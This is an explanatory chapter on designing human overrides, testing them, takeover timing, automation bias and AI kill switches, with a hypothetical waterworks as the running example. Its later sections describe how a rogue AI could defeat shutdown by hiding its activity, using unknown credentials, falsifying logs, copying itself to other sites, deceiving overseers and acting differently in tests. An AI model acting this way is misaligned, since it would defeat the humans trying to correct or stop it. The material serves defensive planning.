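In 2025, Oslo's public transport operator, Ruter, tested two electric buses in an isolated space inside a mountain and described the results in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. One was a new model from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Only the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air. Yutong also had access to the bus's control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. The cameras on the buses were not connected to the internet.

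Fortune (2025) reported that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter was more careful, writing that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus or make it unusable, and it did not report stopping one. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong rejected the concern, saying that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not control of the vehicle.

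Yutong's statement is partly about how it uses the link, while Ruter examined what the link makes possible. What the link makes possible matters more for security, because an intruder at Yutong, or a government giving the company orders, wouldn't have to follow Yutong's policy.

Ruter found that the bus had only one connection between the outside world and its critical functions, which makes the bus easy to isolate. Ruter is also developing firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals, so that it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. The delay may not help much, because the manufacturer controls and encrypts the update process (Breivik and Tjomsland, 2026, *ITS Norway mener*). Ruter might see that an update has arrived without being able to tell what it does.

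Breivik and Tjomsland were responding to a popular suggestion that bus companies could simply remove the SIM card. Ruter's tests never demonstrated this, and researchers planned to try it in autumn 2026. Signals can also get in through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite receivers, and a hidden electronic SIM could provide the same connection as the removable one.

Ruter's 1,401 buses include 305 made in China, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. One manufacturer's link could therefore affect many buses at once. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026), Norway's transport ministry proposed security guidance for public buyers in August 2026, along with an exemption from the zero-emission rule for new buses where security requires it. The ministry set a November 19 deadline for responses. Breivik and Tjomsland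 argue that switching to diesel wouldn't solve the problem, because software controls modern buses whatever fuel they use.

The works has the same problem with the supplier of its AI and pumps. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask whether a product can run without continuous internet access, and warn that a vendor may not disclose functions that make outside connections. The works should list every radio and network socket in the equipment, then disconnect the known links and check that the pumps still run and the override still works.

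### Logging in without a network

An override needs a lock that doesn't depend on the network. The simplest is a metal key. For a remote link, each authorized person can carry a card that signs commands with a secret digital key, and the device at the pump can check the signatures itself. The device stores only the matching public keys, which can't create signatures, so someone who steals it can't forge a command.

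Offline checking makes it harder to cancel a lost card, because the device can't look up a list of stolen ones. A technician might have to visit all forty works to cancel it. The works could limit the damage by issuing cards that expire after three months. But if a card expires on the night of an emergency, its holder can't use the override. The device could still accept an expired card to switch to the fallback controller, while refusing it for anything riskier.

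Two-person approval protects against a single stolen card or a single dishonest employee. It can also make the override unavailable. Suppose that each authorized person has a 90% chance of being reachable within ten minutes. If two particular people must both approve, the override works in time only 0.9² = 81% of the time. If any two of four people can approve, it works with probability

1 − 0.1⁴ − 4 × 0.9 × 0.1³ = 99.6%.

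Four cards give an attacker more to steal, but the attacker now needs two of them. If each card has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that an attacker gets at least one of the four is about 0.4%, and the chance of getting at least two is about 0.0006%. Most of that advantage is lost if the staff keep their cards in the same drawer.

### Easy to use or hard to misuse

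Each security measure on the override slows down the people who need it. Facebook acknowledged that its own security had delayed the repair in 2021, but considered much better daily security worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That choice is defensible for a social network, but would be harder to defend for a system where a few hours' delay could injure people.

The works doesn't have to make one choice for every command. It can match each lock to the harm that misuse would cause and the time available:

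| Override command | If someone misuses it | Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Switch dosing to the fallback controller | Some chlorine goes to waste | None on site, a card for the remote link |
| Stop the dosing | Too little chlorine in about four hours | One person with a key |
| Stop the water pumps | The tank is empty in six hours | Two people |
| Raise the upper chlorine limit | An overdose could reach the town | Two people, with a key at the pump |

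Staff will need the first command most urgently, and it is also the least harmful to get wrong, so a large unlocked switch is appropriate. The switch can be left unlocked only because the works has a good fallback controller. Without one, the quickest response to a suspect AI would be to stop the dosing or the pumps, and a switch that made this easy would also make it easy to harm the town.

The plant can discourage misuse of the override switch without slowing anyone down. A thin glass cover takes a second to break but shows that someone has used the switch. Each use can also sound an alarm in the control room and send a message to the plant manager. These measures wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but they should reduce accidents and prevent secret use.

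### Testing for hidden failures

An override can fail months before anyone needs it. A corroded contact or an empty battery causes no trouble while the AI is running normally. Staff discover such a failure only when they use the override or carry out a *proof test*, in which they operate it to check that it works.

Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and staff test the override every τ hours and repair any fault they find. Just after a test, the chance that the override has failed is close to zero. It rises steadily to about λτ just before the next test, so the average is

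λτ/2.

If the override channel fails twice per million hours, or once every 57 years, yearly tests leave an average probability of 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.9% that it won't work when needed. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.07%.

For two redundant paths, Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) give the approximation

[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

The first term covers independent failures, and the second covers shared ones. The first is divided by 3 because the square of a quantity that rises steadily from zero averages one-third of its final value. If β is 10%, two paths with yearly tests are both down 0.096% of the time, and shared failures account for about nine-tenths of that. Staff can reduce the shared part by testing one path in January and the other in July, as long as they check both whenever they find a fault in either. A shared fault then stays hidden for at most six months instead of a year.

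More frequent testing isn't always better, since the override may be unavailable during the test. If each test takes it out of service for an hour, the total time out of action depends on the interval like this:

| Test interval | Hidden failures | Time in testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.88% | 0.01% | 0.89% |
| One month | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.21% |
| One week | 0.02% | 0.60% | 0.61% |

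The best test interval here is √(2 × 1 hour / λ) = 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If someone stands by at the hand valve during each test, the hour spent testing matters less and the works can test more often.

The formula also assumes that the test reveals every fault. Pressing the stop button and seeing a lamp light up doesn't prove that the contactor opened. If the monthly test can find only 80% of possible failures and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years, the average failure probability is about 1.8%, twice as high as with a complete test once a year. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) treats the share of failures a test can find as a separate quantity, "proof test coverage", and discusses how to estimate it for sensors and for the valves and switches they control.

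A complete test at the works would start with the selector switch and end with the flow gauge on the chlorine line. At least once a year, staff should also run the test with the AI, the plant's network and the login server disconnected, while the fallback controller keeps the water safe. Rogers's drills before its outage hadn't exposed the missing backup link or the staff's dependence on Rogers phones. Facebook had practised for the loss of a whole region but never for the loss of its backbone.

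The works should also compare the test results with the failure rate it assumed. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) gives methods for updating the rate and the test interval from experience. At a rate of two hidden failures per million hours, the company should expect about 0.7 a year across forty works with one override each. If staff find three in the first year, the rate may be closer to 8.6 per million. Yearly tests would then leave each override out of action almost 4% of the time, and the company would have to test every three months to get back to about 0.9%.

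## Whether people can take control in time, and how to restart

A tested override with its own path to the pump helps only if somebody uses it before the harm happens. That person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, reach the control and act. All five steps have to fit within the time to harm:

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_reach + t_act < time to harm.

### The time budget at the waterworks

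The earlier figure of 1.7 hours for an overdose assumed that the water mixes in the hilltop tank before anyone drinks it. Suppose a few streets take their water straight from the main that runs up to the tank, and the water reaches them 30 minutes after leaving the works. At night the works is unstaffed, and the operator on call lives 20 minutes away.

| Step | Minutes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
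| Noticing the alarm | 5 | 5 |
| Working out what is wrong | 10 | 15 |
| Deciding what to do | 1 | 16 |
| Driving to the works | 20 | 36 |
| Switching to the fallback controller and closing the valve to those streets | 2 | 38 |

Noticing, diagnosing and driving take 35 minutes, so the bad water gets to the homes before the operator gets to the works.

The operator could save 10 minutes by switching to the fallback controller before diagnosing the problem, since switching does so little harm. That would cut the total to 28 minutes and leave two minutes to spare, but a snowy road would use those up.

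A better solution is an automatic valve at the outlet that diverts the water into an empty basin when a separate meter detects a bad dose. At the night-time flow of 200 cubic metres an hour, a 200-cubic-metre basin takes an hour to fill, while the hilltop tank supplies the town. This gives the operator 90 minutes, an hour from the basin and half an hour from the main. Without the valve, nobody can use the override in time at night.

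Automatically shutting off the chlorine wouldn't help these streets as much, because untreated water would reach them half an hour later.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Ten minutes may not be enough to work out what is wrong. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) reports that manual operators at industrial plants often came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator just woken by an alarm hasn't had that time. If understanding the problem takes 30 minutes, the total at the works rises from 38 minutes to 58. That still fits within 90 minutes, but it wouldn't if the operator lived an hour away.

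Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can add to the problems of human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails, two tasks she thought people were badly placed to do.

Even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the works' chlorine pipe has a slow leak, the AI will raise the feed, and the reading will stay at 1 milligram per litre until the dosing pump reaches its maximum output.

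Taking over is difficult because manual skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to change a setting and when. Suppose the chlorine reading is 0.6 and takes 27 minutes to respond to a change in dose. A practised operator raises the dose by 0.4 and waits. An operator who is out of practice sees no change after 10 minutes and adds another 0.4, then does the same 10 minutes later. The dose has now risen by 1.2, and the operator will probably cut it too far once the reading rises.

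Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely intervene. She also worried that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation wouldn't have. Her paper is mainly an argument, and some of the best evidence for and against it came later.

### Drivers who have to take over

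Drivers of partly automated cars may have only seconds to take control. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from the warning or hazard to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent, or if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

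*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that drivers' average times to take control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so the drivers had no reason to hurry.

The mean takeover time is a poor guide to a safe time budget because some drivers are much slower than average. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median in the studies that reported both. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for data with a long tail of high values, this ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds imply that about 1.4% of drivers need more than 7 seconds to start steering. Many experiments have used 7 seconds as the whole time budget.

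A driver who has started to steer may still not understand the situation. Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers with a time budget of 7 seconds to take over had low awareness of their surroundings. They recommend setting the budget by predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the suggested budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. However, drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

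These results support Bainbridge's view that people who must act quickly do so on little information. They also suggest that practice helps, since a single earlier takeover made drivers faster.

### Automation bias

Operators also have to be willing to doubt the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two common forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. At the works, an operator might skip the hand test because every reading on the screen looks normal. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction, such as advice from the AI to cut the chlorine.

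Knowing the technology well doesn't prevent drivers from losing attention. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot, which steers the car but requires the driver to stay alert. He wrote in an email that he had grown so comfortable that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings and checks on drivers. US regulators opened an investigation into the updated system four months later.

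More reliable automation can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Bainbridge predicted something similar, but she advised against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

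Making it easier for operators to disagree with the AI may help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If an operator at the works can accept the AI's dose with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the extra effort will probably lead them to accept some bad doses.

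### Polish endoscopists after AI arrived

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

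Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%. The AI therefore appeared to help compared with unaided work in the same months, but the rate was still lower than before its introduction.

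The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that this workload could have caused the fall in detection rate. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

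In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) described the effect as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. Van de Sande and colleagues thought this became unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials still had to establish whether the effect was real.

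A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp (a growth, not always an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres:

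| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's odds ratio for adenomas was 0.69. A loss that large therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a small one is possible. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by the researchers behind another study, also reported that unaided detection held up. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

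The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. If so, the Polish study is the better guide for the waterworks, whose operators would have to take over on the day the AI failed, not after months of working without it. The evidence for lasting skill loss is weak, but the works should still plan for operators to perform somewhat worse at first than they did before they used AI.

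### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

Manual control worked well after an attack on Ukraine's power grid on December 23, 2015. The attackers took over operators' computers at three distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carried remote commands to the substations, so the operators couldn't close the breakers again from the control room.

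Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. They restored power to everyone within about six hours, and the companies ran parts of their networks manually for weeks afterwards.

The crews succeeded partly because the breakers still had working manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. They also had time, since a winter power cut of a few hours is serious but most people can get through it.

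### The trim wheel on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX also had a manual control, but two crews could not save their aircraft. Software called MCAS, which was not an AI, could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and false readings led to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

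Pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the stabilizer's electric motor, then move the stabilizer back by turning a wheel in the cockpit. A different crew did this on the Indonesian aircraft the day before it crashed, and landed safely.

The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but couldn't move the stabilizer by hand. The aircraft was flying at over 340 knots, and air pressing on the tail can make the trim wheel too stiff to turn. This force grows roughly with the square of the speed, so it is about 85% higher at 340 knots than at 250. Pilots of early 737s learned to relieve it by briefly letting the nose drop, but the Ethiopian crew had little height to do this. They apparently switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after takeoff.

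Boeing had assumed that pilots would start to respond to an MCAS fault within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. After the crashes, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how far it could move the stabilizer, and US regulators required simulator training for pilots.

An override can fail because of the emergency it is meant to handle. A hand valve that turns easily during maintenance may be impossible to close against the pressure of a running pump. Staff should test the valve under the highest pressure that could occur, and the weakest person on the rota should be able to close it at that pressure.

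### Practice, staffing and their costs

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, precise reactions. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators should practise solving unfamiliar problems as well as following procedures.

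Switching the AI off now and then may not be enough. In the second part of the Polish study, nearly half of the colonoscopies were already unaided. If the AI caused the fall in detection, doing that many unaided didn't prevent it. People may also need feedback on how well they work without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling practice without AI and measuring performance with and without it separately. The works could record how far the chlorine strays from 1 milligram per litre whenever an operator sets the dose by hand, and show each operator the results.

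Suppose that each of the works' five operators runs the dosing by hand for two hours a month, with the guard still on. That makes 120 hours a year. At $60 an hour for labour and wasted chlorine, it costs $7,200. Suppose also that the AI loses its integrity once in ten years, that a failed takeover costs $1,000,000, and that practice raises the chance of a successful takeover from 70% to 90%. The expected saving is

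0.1 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 a year.

The practice is worth its cost on these figures. Doubling the amount of practice wouldn't be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success only to 92%, because the extra $7,200 would save just $2,000.

Night staff cost much more. Covering 16 hours every night takes 112 hours a week, or about three and a half full-time jobs, allowing for holidays and sick leave. At $80,000 each, that is $280,000 a year. If the basin and its automatic valve cost $300,000 to build, they become cheaper than night staff after just over a year.

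A company with forty works and ten people on call could take manual control of only ten works at once. The fallback controllers would have to run the other thirty, so the company should practise deciding which works need a person first.

A full drill should start with an unexpected alarm at night and end when the operator reaches the switch. Somebody should time each step, because nobody can tell from a total of 38 minutes whether the operator lost time diagnosing the fault or looking for the key. The slowest drill is a better guide than the average to whether people can take control in time. In some drills, the screens should show normal readings while a colleague reports a strong smell of chlorine, so that operators practise doubting the AI.

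### Restarting after a stop

Once the operator has taken over, the fallback controller can run the works for weeks, so nobody needs to rush the AI back into service. The stop should stay latched until the following steps are complete.

To preserve evidence, staff should disconnect the suspect computer from the network but leave it powered, because switching it off erases its working memory. They can then copy the memory, the disk and the guard's log, and keep samples of the treated water. Installing the replacement software on a spare computer leaves the original available to investigators.

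Staff should restore the AI from a copy that was made before any tampering and that neither the AI nor the plant's network could have altered. If an attacker changed the AI in March and staff notice in June, the May backup contains the change too. Staff should compare the copy's fingerprint with one that the supplier sends by a separate route. They also need to check the guard's limits, the sensors' calibration and the data the AI learned from, and replace passwords and keys. Before restoring the copy, they should make sure the attacker is out of the network, or the attacker may alter it too.

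Staff also need to find the cause, since a clean copy won't fix a flawed approved version or a dirty sensor.

**The AI runs in advice-only mode.** It now receives live readings and calculates its orders, but the orders go to a screen instead of the pumps. To limit automation bias, operators should write down the dose they would choose before they see the AI's.

A few weeks of good advice prove less than they seem to. If the AI handles 28 morning rushes without a mistake, the works can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below

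1 − 0.05^(1/28) ≈ 10% of mornings.

Running the AI on a year of recorded data as well would cover storms and droughts that those four weeks missed. An attacker could still have designed the AI to behave well until it regained control, so the limits on it should stay in place afterwards.

**Return control in stages.** The works can start with the function that would do the least harm if the AI were still faulty. The people who sign should be those who already have authority over each function:

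| Stage | What the AI controls | Minimum time | Who signs to begin it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, advice only | 4 weeks | Plant manager |
| 2 | The choice of cheap hours | 1 week | Shift operator |
| 3 | The pumps, with 1,400 cubic metres in the tank before the morning rush | 2 weeks | Plant manager |
| 4 | Chlorine between 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre | 4 weeks | Plant manager and chemist |
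| 5 | Chlorine within its normal limits | No limit | Plant manager and chemist |

At each handover, the AI should start from the current settings and change them gradually. Otherwise it might suddenly change a dose that the fallback controller was holding steady. An unexplained alarm at any stage should put the fallback controller back in charge and return the AI to advice-only mode. A company with forty works should complete all five stages at one before starting at the others, in case the fault returns.

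Each signature should come from a named person who has a named deputy and is free to refuse. The supplier can provide evidence but shouldn't sign, because it has an interest in declaring its product fixed. The signed record should state what went wrong, what staff checked and what they still don't know. If nobody has found the cause, the AI should go no further than stage 4, where the guard keeps the dose close to 1 milligram per litre.

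## Shutting down an AI model or agent

The AI that controls the pumps runs on a computer at the waterworks, so staff can disconnect it themselves. The agent that orders chlorine is harder to stop if its language model runs in another company's data center and also serves hospitals, banks and thousands of other customers. In that case, the waterworks can cut off its own access to the model, but only other companies can shut the model down.

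A *kill switch* is a mechanism that quickly stops a system or cuts off its ability to act. An AI model can have several, which differ in who controls them and what else they shut off.

### From one session to a whole data center

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the places where someone can intervene "intervention levels". Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and may not be the model's developer. Most levels offer both narrow and broad stops. On a network, for example, the owner can block one address or cut the connections between many. In a data center, the owner can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

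For the chlorine agent, the levels might look like this:

| What stops | Who holds the switch | What else it cuts off |
|---|---|---|
| One session | The works or the model company | The order in progress |
| The works' account | The model company | Every other agent the works runs on that model |
| The agent's credentials | Whoever issued them, such as the chlorine supplier | Any program that shares them |
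| The model service | The model company or its cloud provider | Every customer of that model |
| Network links | Internet providers or the data center's operator | Other traffic on the same links |
| Chips | The data center's operator | Other jobs on those chips |
| The data center | Its operator | Every company with computers there |

If the agent starts ordering too much chlorine, revoking its credentials with the supplier is enough to stop it. In a similar example from TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*, a financial agent misroutes payments, and the firm disables it and blocks its access until staff have restored the last good configuration.

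The lower rows of the table are for cases where nobody can stop the agent more precisely. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that the strongest systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not shut them down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches in chips and limits on the links between chips as possible controls. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that each chip could need a message every minute to keep working. Like an expiring credential, this design would fail closed, so a fault at the sender could stop every chip that relied on the message, including those serving hospitals.

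Feldgoise and colleagues recommend choosing a switch that fits the incident. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the company can cut off that person's access. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader stops at once. Before ordering a stop, officials need to know where the incident comes from, which switch would work with the least disruption, who owns it, and how they will check that it worked. Finding the owner's phone number can take hours during an emergency, so the works should keep it on the same paper list as its responses to failures.

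### The six rungs of the Brown ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026), lists the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in order of escalation. Cutting the grid connection comes last because it is the least precise response and costs the most.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
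| 2 | Disconnect the network or revoke credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data center operators | Someone misses a path, or the legal powers don't fit |
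| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Rung 5 is difficult because every network path has to close. If 20 companies each have an independent 95% chance of acting in time, the chance that all 20 do so is only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Colgan and colleagues describe four situations in which the upper rungs could fail. The developer may refuse to act, may be unable to, or may have had its own systems turned against it, or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable AI could cause all four by deceiving the people in charge or corrupting their information. Five earlier rungs therefore offer less protection than they seem to, because one deception could defeat several of them in a common-cause failure.

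This could happen under an ordinary business arrangement. In one of their scenarios, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. The license restricts what the firm may sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent, so rung 3 fails. Rungs 1 and 2 fail because the firm's logs are false and nobody has a complete list of the agent's credentials. A customer can reduce this risk by asking, before signing, who could stop the agent if the customer couldn't.

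### Backup power and copies elsewhere

Data centers have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Using backup power is sometimes official policy. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centers on the East Coast to use their generators during a heatwave, which left more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

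To be sure of cutting the power, someone has to stop the generators and batteries as well as the grid supply, which usually means getting the data center's staff to help. Rung 6 therefore partly depends on the same people as rung 4. The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026) reports that rapid swings in power demand make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected, but a shutdown plan should not rely on these failures because they may not happen when needed.

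The paper also includes an important caveat. Its analysis applies to agents that can't quickly restart elsewhere, and some agents apparently can. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many small and inconspicuous sites could host a copy. A power cut works only if

t_detect + t_order + t_cut < t_restart,

where t_restart is the time the agent needs to start running somewhere else. Suppose detection takes one day, getting an order takes two, and the generators have fuel for two more. The power goes off after five days, which is useless against an agent that can restart in one. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) notes that an agent might copy itself while officials were still seeking a court order.

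Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power is most useful in a middle range of cases, where the system is moderately dangerous and runs on hardware that officials can identify. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three options for the extreme case of an AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI sent to counter the rogue one. The first two would also disable much of what they were meant to protect. Vermeer told Hall that stopping an AI locally can be as simple as unplugging a cable, but stopping one worldwide would be almost impossible.

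### RAND on responding to a loss of control

Companies and governments also have to recognize an emergency before they can respond to it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND study, define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They found gaps at three stages:

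- **Detection.** Governments and companies don't agree on which warning signs matter. Detection relies mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, but a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Models that anyone can download and modify are especially difficult to monitor.
- **Escalation.** No clear threshold exists for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment.** Firewalls and other ordinary security measures may not be enough, and containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

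They recommend shared criteria for detection, tracking of computing resources, and protection for employees who report problems. They also say developers should write escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are quick and flexible. RAND has run exercises in which participants play a US National Security Council committee responding to an AI crisis.

The waterworks' cost rule, to halt when the probability p that something is wrong exceeds H/C, could supply some of the missing thresholds. Suppose C, the damage from an agent that has gone wrong, is $10 million, and any of these stops would prevent it:

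| What stops | Cost of stopping, H | Stop when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $1,000 | 0.01% |
| One customer's account | $100,000 | 1% |
| The model, for all customers | $5,000,000 | 50% |
| The whole data center | $20,000,000 | Never |

A company should therefore be quick to use the narrow stops and move to a broader one if they don't work. The thresholds fall as the possible damage grows. If the agent could do $1 billion of damage, stopping the data center would be worthwhile once p passed 2%.

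OpenAI wants to automate some of these decisions. Axios reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitoring the written reasoning of other AIs. This could save minutes, but it suits some levels of shutdown better than others. A monitor that checks 10 million sessions a day and is wrong once in 100,000 checks causes 100 false stops a day. That is tolerable if each one ends a single session, but not if each one shuts down the model for everybody.

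### Hospitals and firms that depend on the model

Users bear most of the $5 million cost of stopping the model. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is becoming essential to managing power grids, transport and communications, and that replacing workers with it will leave fewer chances for people to step in. It calls for operators to add safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt firms' daily work and says they need a plan for it.

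A hospital might use a language model to draft letters and sort patients' messages by urgency. If the model stops, the letters can wait until the next day, but the messages still need prompt attention because one may be from a patient with chest pain. The hospital's software could make this worse by treating a missing urgency score as "not urgent", much as Cloudflare's old proxy gave every visitor a bot score of zero. It should send unscored messages to a nurse.

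A simple fallback could search the messages for phrases such as "chest pain" and put the matching messages first, while nurses read the rest in order of arrival. It would be slower and miss some cases the model would have caught. The hospital could also switch to a second AI product, but it should check that this product doesn't run on the same model or in the same data center as the first. If a thousand hospitals choose the same backup, they may overload it within minutes.

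Fallbacks also make the kill switch easier to justify using. Suppose the 1,000 hospitals bear $4 million of the $5 million cost of a shutdown, or $4,000 each. If each has a fallback that reduces its loss to $400, the total cost falls to $1.4 million, and the threshold for stopping the model drops from 50% to 14%. Without fallbacks, the model company has to be much surer before it stops an AI that many people depend on.

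Vermeer told Hall that model companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even one that is trivial to build, because a shutdown is costly and helps their competitors. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries should treat resilience as a core part of competing in AI, since damaging incidents may keep happening in a world full of agents.

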